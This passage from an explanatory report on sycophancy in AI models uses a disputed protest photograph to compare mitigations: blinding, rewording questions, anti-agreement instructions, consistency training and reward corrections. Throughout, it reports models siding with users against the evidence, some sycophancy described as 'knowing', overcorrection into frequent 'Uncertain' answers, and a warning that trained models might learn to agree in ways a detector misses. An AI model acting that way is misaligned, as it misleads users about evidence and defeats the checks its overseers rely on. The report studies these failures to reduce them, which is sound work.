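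Removing irrelevant identities reduced the differences between users by an average of 77% across three open models and four sets of questions, though many of these differences were small to begin with. On the questions about misconceptions, the gap between Llama's accuracy for each kind of user and its overall average fell from 0.89 points to 0.15. Its accuracy was then almost the same as when the prompt contained no identity. Instructing the models not to use the user's identity was less reliable, and made the differences 32% larger on a set of harmful requests. None of the 18 identities was political.

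Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, studied whether a model takes the user's side. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates over when to wash up. Every prompt contained both people's accounts, and each account appeared once as "my side" and once as "their side". GPT-4.1's log-odds of backing a position were 9.34 higher on average when the position was the user's, enough to turn a 1% chance into a 99% one.

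They then had a fresh copy of each model judge the same dispute with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", and showed its answer to the copy whose input showed which side the user was on. GPT-4.1 accepted 79% of the blinded answers. This greatly reduced its bias toward the user, but some remained. It accepted 83% of the answers that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't.

Christian and Mazor interpret this gap as knowing sycophancy, because the model could see a blinded answer. The figures can't establish a motive, but they are a good reason not to let the copy that writes the reply overrule the blinded verdict. At those rates, a blinded verdict of "genuine" would reach Ruth 83% of the time and Glenn 76%.

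Asking a model to blind itself didn't work. In a separate experiment on decisions such as whether to approve a loan, Christian and Mazor added a version of the case without the person's race and gender and told the model to consider only that version, though the original details were still in the conversation. GPT-4.1's answers ended up further from those it gave without seeing race and gender than if the researchers had done nothing, with an average difference of 7.25 in log-odds instead of 3.85. In the disputes, the models rarely chose to consult a blinded copy of themselves, and often gave it too little information when they did. Developers would therefore have to build blinding into the system, which would take more computing and slow replies.

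### What blinding loses and what it leaves in

A filter that removes too much would discard real testimony. When Ruth writes "I took this picture", she is describing herself, but she is also offering what may be the best evidence available that evening. "As an officer who was in the square, I can tell you nobody hit anyone" combines an identity with a claim to have seen the event. A sensible filter would remove users' identities and opinions but keep their accounts of how they say they know something. The assistant can't rely on Ruth's word alone to confirm that she took the picture, but it can ask her for the original file and any pictures she took just before and after it.

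Dropping opinions costs little by comparison, because a partisan's opinion is much weaker evidence than a reliable witness's word.

Zhang and colleagues' filter handled simple messages well. They inspected 500 rewritten questions and agreed with 98.8% of the results. Its mistakes included removing "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. Separating politics from testimony in the same message would be harder. The filter also detects only identities that users state outright, so it would miss Glenn's politics if he revealed them through his choice of words.

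Withholding information about the user from an assistant doesn't remove the political cues in the image. Dror and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit with handwriting and voice samples, whose words can reveal what a case is about. A photograph of an officer beating a demonstrator obviously hurts the police, so an assistant with a fixed political lean would still slant its verdict, and Ruth and Glenn would receive the same one.

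### Asking instead of asserting

Users can do some of the blinding themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one person who now asks open questions that don't hint at the preferred answer, and another who asks what they are overlooking. An assistant could also reword the question for them. *Ask don't tell* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models are less sycophantic when they turn a user's statement into a question before answering it.

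Glenn might instead assert that the picture is fake and ask the assistant to check for itself. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) tested that combination on seven open models with questions in six African languages. After a model had answered correctly, a follow-up message either suggested a wrong answer as a possibility or stated that it was correct, with or without a request to verify independently. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer.

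| Follow-up message | Without a request to verify | With a request to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests the wrong answer | 54% | 27% |
| States that the wrong answer is correct | 75% | 67% |

Asking for verification halved the switching when the message only suggested an answer, but barely helped when it asserted one. So Glenn would do better to drop "this is fake" than to add "but check for yourself". The exact figures depend heavily on wording. In one test, paraphrasing the message in Twi cut Qwen3-8B's switching from 71% to 4%.

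Users may not reduce the shift by sounding less certain. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as what to name a cat. The models agreed 48% of the time after a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?"), 41% when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% when the user ended with "maybe?". Part of that increase may be reasonable, since a model can agree without contradiction that either name might be better. These choices also have no correct answer, unlike the question of whether a photograph is real. Still, asking "is this real?" looks safer than writing "this is fake, maybe?"

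### Telling the model not to agree

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, but they can overcorrect. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to favour the user in the disputes, its bias reversed: on average, its log-odds of backing a position were 5.94 lower when the position belonged to the user. An assistant that overcorrected like this with photographs might doubt a genuine picture because the user hoped it was real.

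*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) measured the side effects on a larger scale, using 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese web searches. The user stated either the right or the wrong answer, and three models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". In one condition, the prompt also told the model not to go along with the user's view unless it was factually true. The table shows how adding that instruction changed the results, in percentage points.

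| Model | Correct answers when the user is wrong | Correct answers when the user is right | "Uncertain" answers when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | +2.7 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| Qwen-Plus, with reasoning | +7.2 | −6.6 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 | +6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | −3.2 | −6.7 | +7.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | −4.3 | −10.2 | +13.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, with reasoning | −4.5 | −3.6 | +4.1 |

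When the user was wrong, the instruction reduced wrong answers in five of the six rows, by as much as 9.3 points. But only Qwen-Plus gave more correct answers. DeepSeek and Doubao mostly replaced wrong answers, and some correct ones, with "Uncertain". When the user was right, accuracy fell in every row.

The results for Qwen-Plus with reasoning are an example of what success might look like. Before the instruction, the model was correct 56% of the time when the user was wrong and 71% when the user was right. Afterwards, the figures were 63% and 64%. If users are right half the time, its average accuracy hardly changed, but its answers depended much less on what the user believed. Ruth and Glenn need this consistency, but users who were right would have noticed only that the model became less accurate.

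The instruction may not be the only cause of the uncertainty. The longer prompt also defined when to answer "Uncertain", while the prompts without the instruction did not. That definition alone could have led the models to give that answer more often.

Instructions can also make a model less likely to follow good sources. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues tried prompts that warned only against deferring to the user. The models adopted fewer of the user's suggestions, but also fewer from experts, textbooks and other sources that the prompt described as reliable. Across four commercial models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. The test included questions that the models had first answered wrongly and would have corrected by following a reliable source. An assistant with such a prompt might resist Glenn's claim that the photograph is fake,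 but also give too little weight to a news agency that had verified it. Shapira and colleagues recommend testing whether a model still changes its answer when it should, as well as whether it holds firm.

### Training a steadier model

Training can, in principle, make a model ignore particular cues without an instruction in every conversation. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method in which Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on synthetic data where the user's opinion was independent of the truth. For photographs of a protest, such data would include equal numbers of supporters who are right, supporters who are wrong, opponents who are right and opponents who are wrong. The model could then score well only by looking at the pictures. The developer would need to know which pictures were genuine, which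 takes work when the pictures are real and disputed.

Consistency training avoids that requirement. Irpan and colleagues asked a model a neutral question and saved its answer. They then added a remark in which the user favoured a wrong answer, and trained the model to still give the saved answer. In a second method, they trained the model so that the numbers it computes internally matched those from the neutral question, without using its answers. The table shows how often models avoided a user's wrong suggestion on a separate set of multiple-choice questions.

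| Model | Before training | After training on answers | After training on internal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 74% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% | 80% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86% | 89% | 87% |

Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by at most 2.5 points in these models. The gains were smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already resisted most wrong suggestions. Other training methods made Gemini worse. When Irpan and colleagues trained it to prefer its neutral answer over the one it gave under the user's influence, the share of wrong suggestions it resisted fell to 73%. When they trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 66%.

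For the Market Square photograph, a developer could save the model's verdict on "Is this real?" and train it to give the same verdict when Glenn mentions his volunteering. The developer wouldn't need to know whether the picture was genuine, but if the saved verdict were wrong, the model would learn to give both users the same wrong verdict. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. For example, including "I took this picture" among the irrelevant remarks would teach it to disregard a witness. And because their training remarks always favoured wrong answers, a model could learn to distrust whatever the user suggests. Adding examples in which the user is right would guard against that.

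Developers could also correct the ratings that reward agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops this stage of training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a mistaken user. In the simplified case described earlier, this gives:

new odds of agreeing = old odds of agreeing × e^(β × (score gap − penalty))

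In the earlier example, where β and the score gap were both 1, training raised the assistant's rate of agreement with Glenn from 40% to 64%. A penalty of 1 would keep it at 40%. A penalty of 2 would lower it to 20%, changing the assistant more than is needed to stop the increase.

Shapira and colleagues derived this correction mathematically but did not train a model with it. In practice, the developer would have to know when the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would teach the assistant to contradict Ruth even when she is right. Training would also need a reliable way to detect agreement. A reply to Glenn that leaves out the evidence for authenticity agrees with him in effect, but a detector that looks for phrases like "you're right" would miss it. The assistant might then learn to agree in ways the detector can't catch. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos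 and Freedman (2024) built a detector for signs of sycophancy inside the reward model, and penalising those signs made several open models less sycophantic.

Some recent commercial models already resist certain phrases, but the resistance seems narrow. In five of the six model families that Parikh compared, the newest models, but generally not the oldest, agreed less often after "right?" than after a neutral question. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 percentage points less often after "right?" but 48 points more often when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking. Parikh also examined four open models and found no resistance to "right?" at any of the training stages tested. The newer commercial models may have had training that the open models lacked, but the comparison can't identify it. If developers train against a few familiar phrases, tests that use the same phrases will make the problem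 look solved.

All these training results come from text. Researchers have also tried to reduce sycophancy in vision-language models, but Liu and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Pi and colleagues, warn that such efforts can stop a model from using correct information from the user. Islam and colleagues worked with images and replaced a model's biased reasoning with correct reasoning, but that would be impossible in ordinary use, where nobody knows in advance which reasoning is correct.

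### When the assistant won't commit

Any of these methods could appear to work by making the assistant answer "I can't tell" more often. If it gave Ruth and Glenn that answer every time, its verdict shift would be zero. With the anti-sycophancy instruction and no reasoning, Doubao answered "Uncertain" to about half the questions, although all of them had known answers.

Uncertain verdicts help people who want to dismiss a genuine picture, so giving them often might increase the liar's dividend, the benefit liars get from being able to call real evidence fake. When a picture is fake, an uncertain verdict lets the person who posted it keep using it. No study seems to have tested how frequent "I can't tell" verdicts affect belief in disputed pictures, and the evidence on "unverifiable" verdicts about headlines is mixed.

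Requiring a verdict every time would be worse, because on the evening after the protest the assistant may not know whether the picture is genuine. But it can be specific about its uncertainty. It could tell both users that it found no sign of alteration and no earlier copy, that the picture is more likely genuine than not, and that the photographer's original file could settle the question. Glenn would have less to quote than if it had said "it is hard to be sure", and Ruth would know what to look for.

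Developers should also require the assistant to be as confident before calling a picture genuine as before calling it fake, and report separately how often it declines to judge genuine pictures and fake ones. An assistant that called pictures fake when it was 70% sure, but genuine only when it was 95% sure, could treat Ruth and Glenn identically and still help people who want to discredit real evidence.
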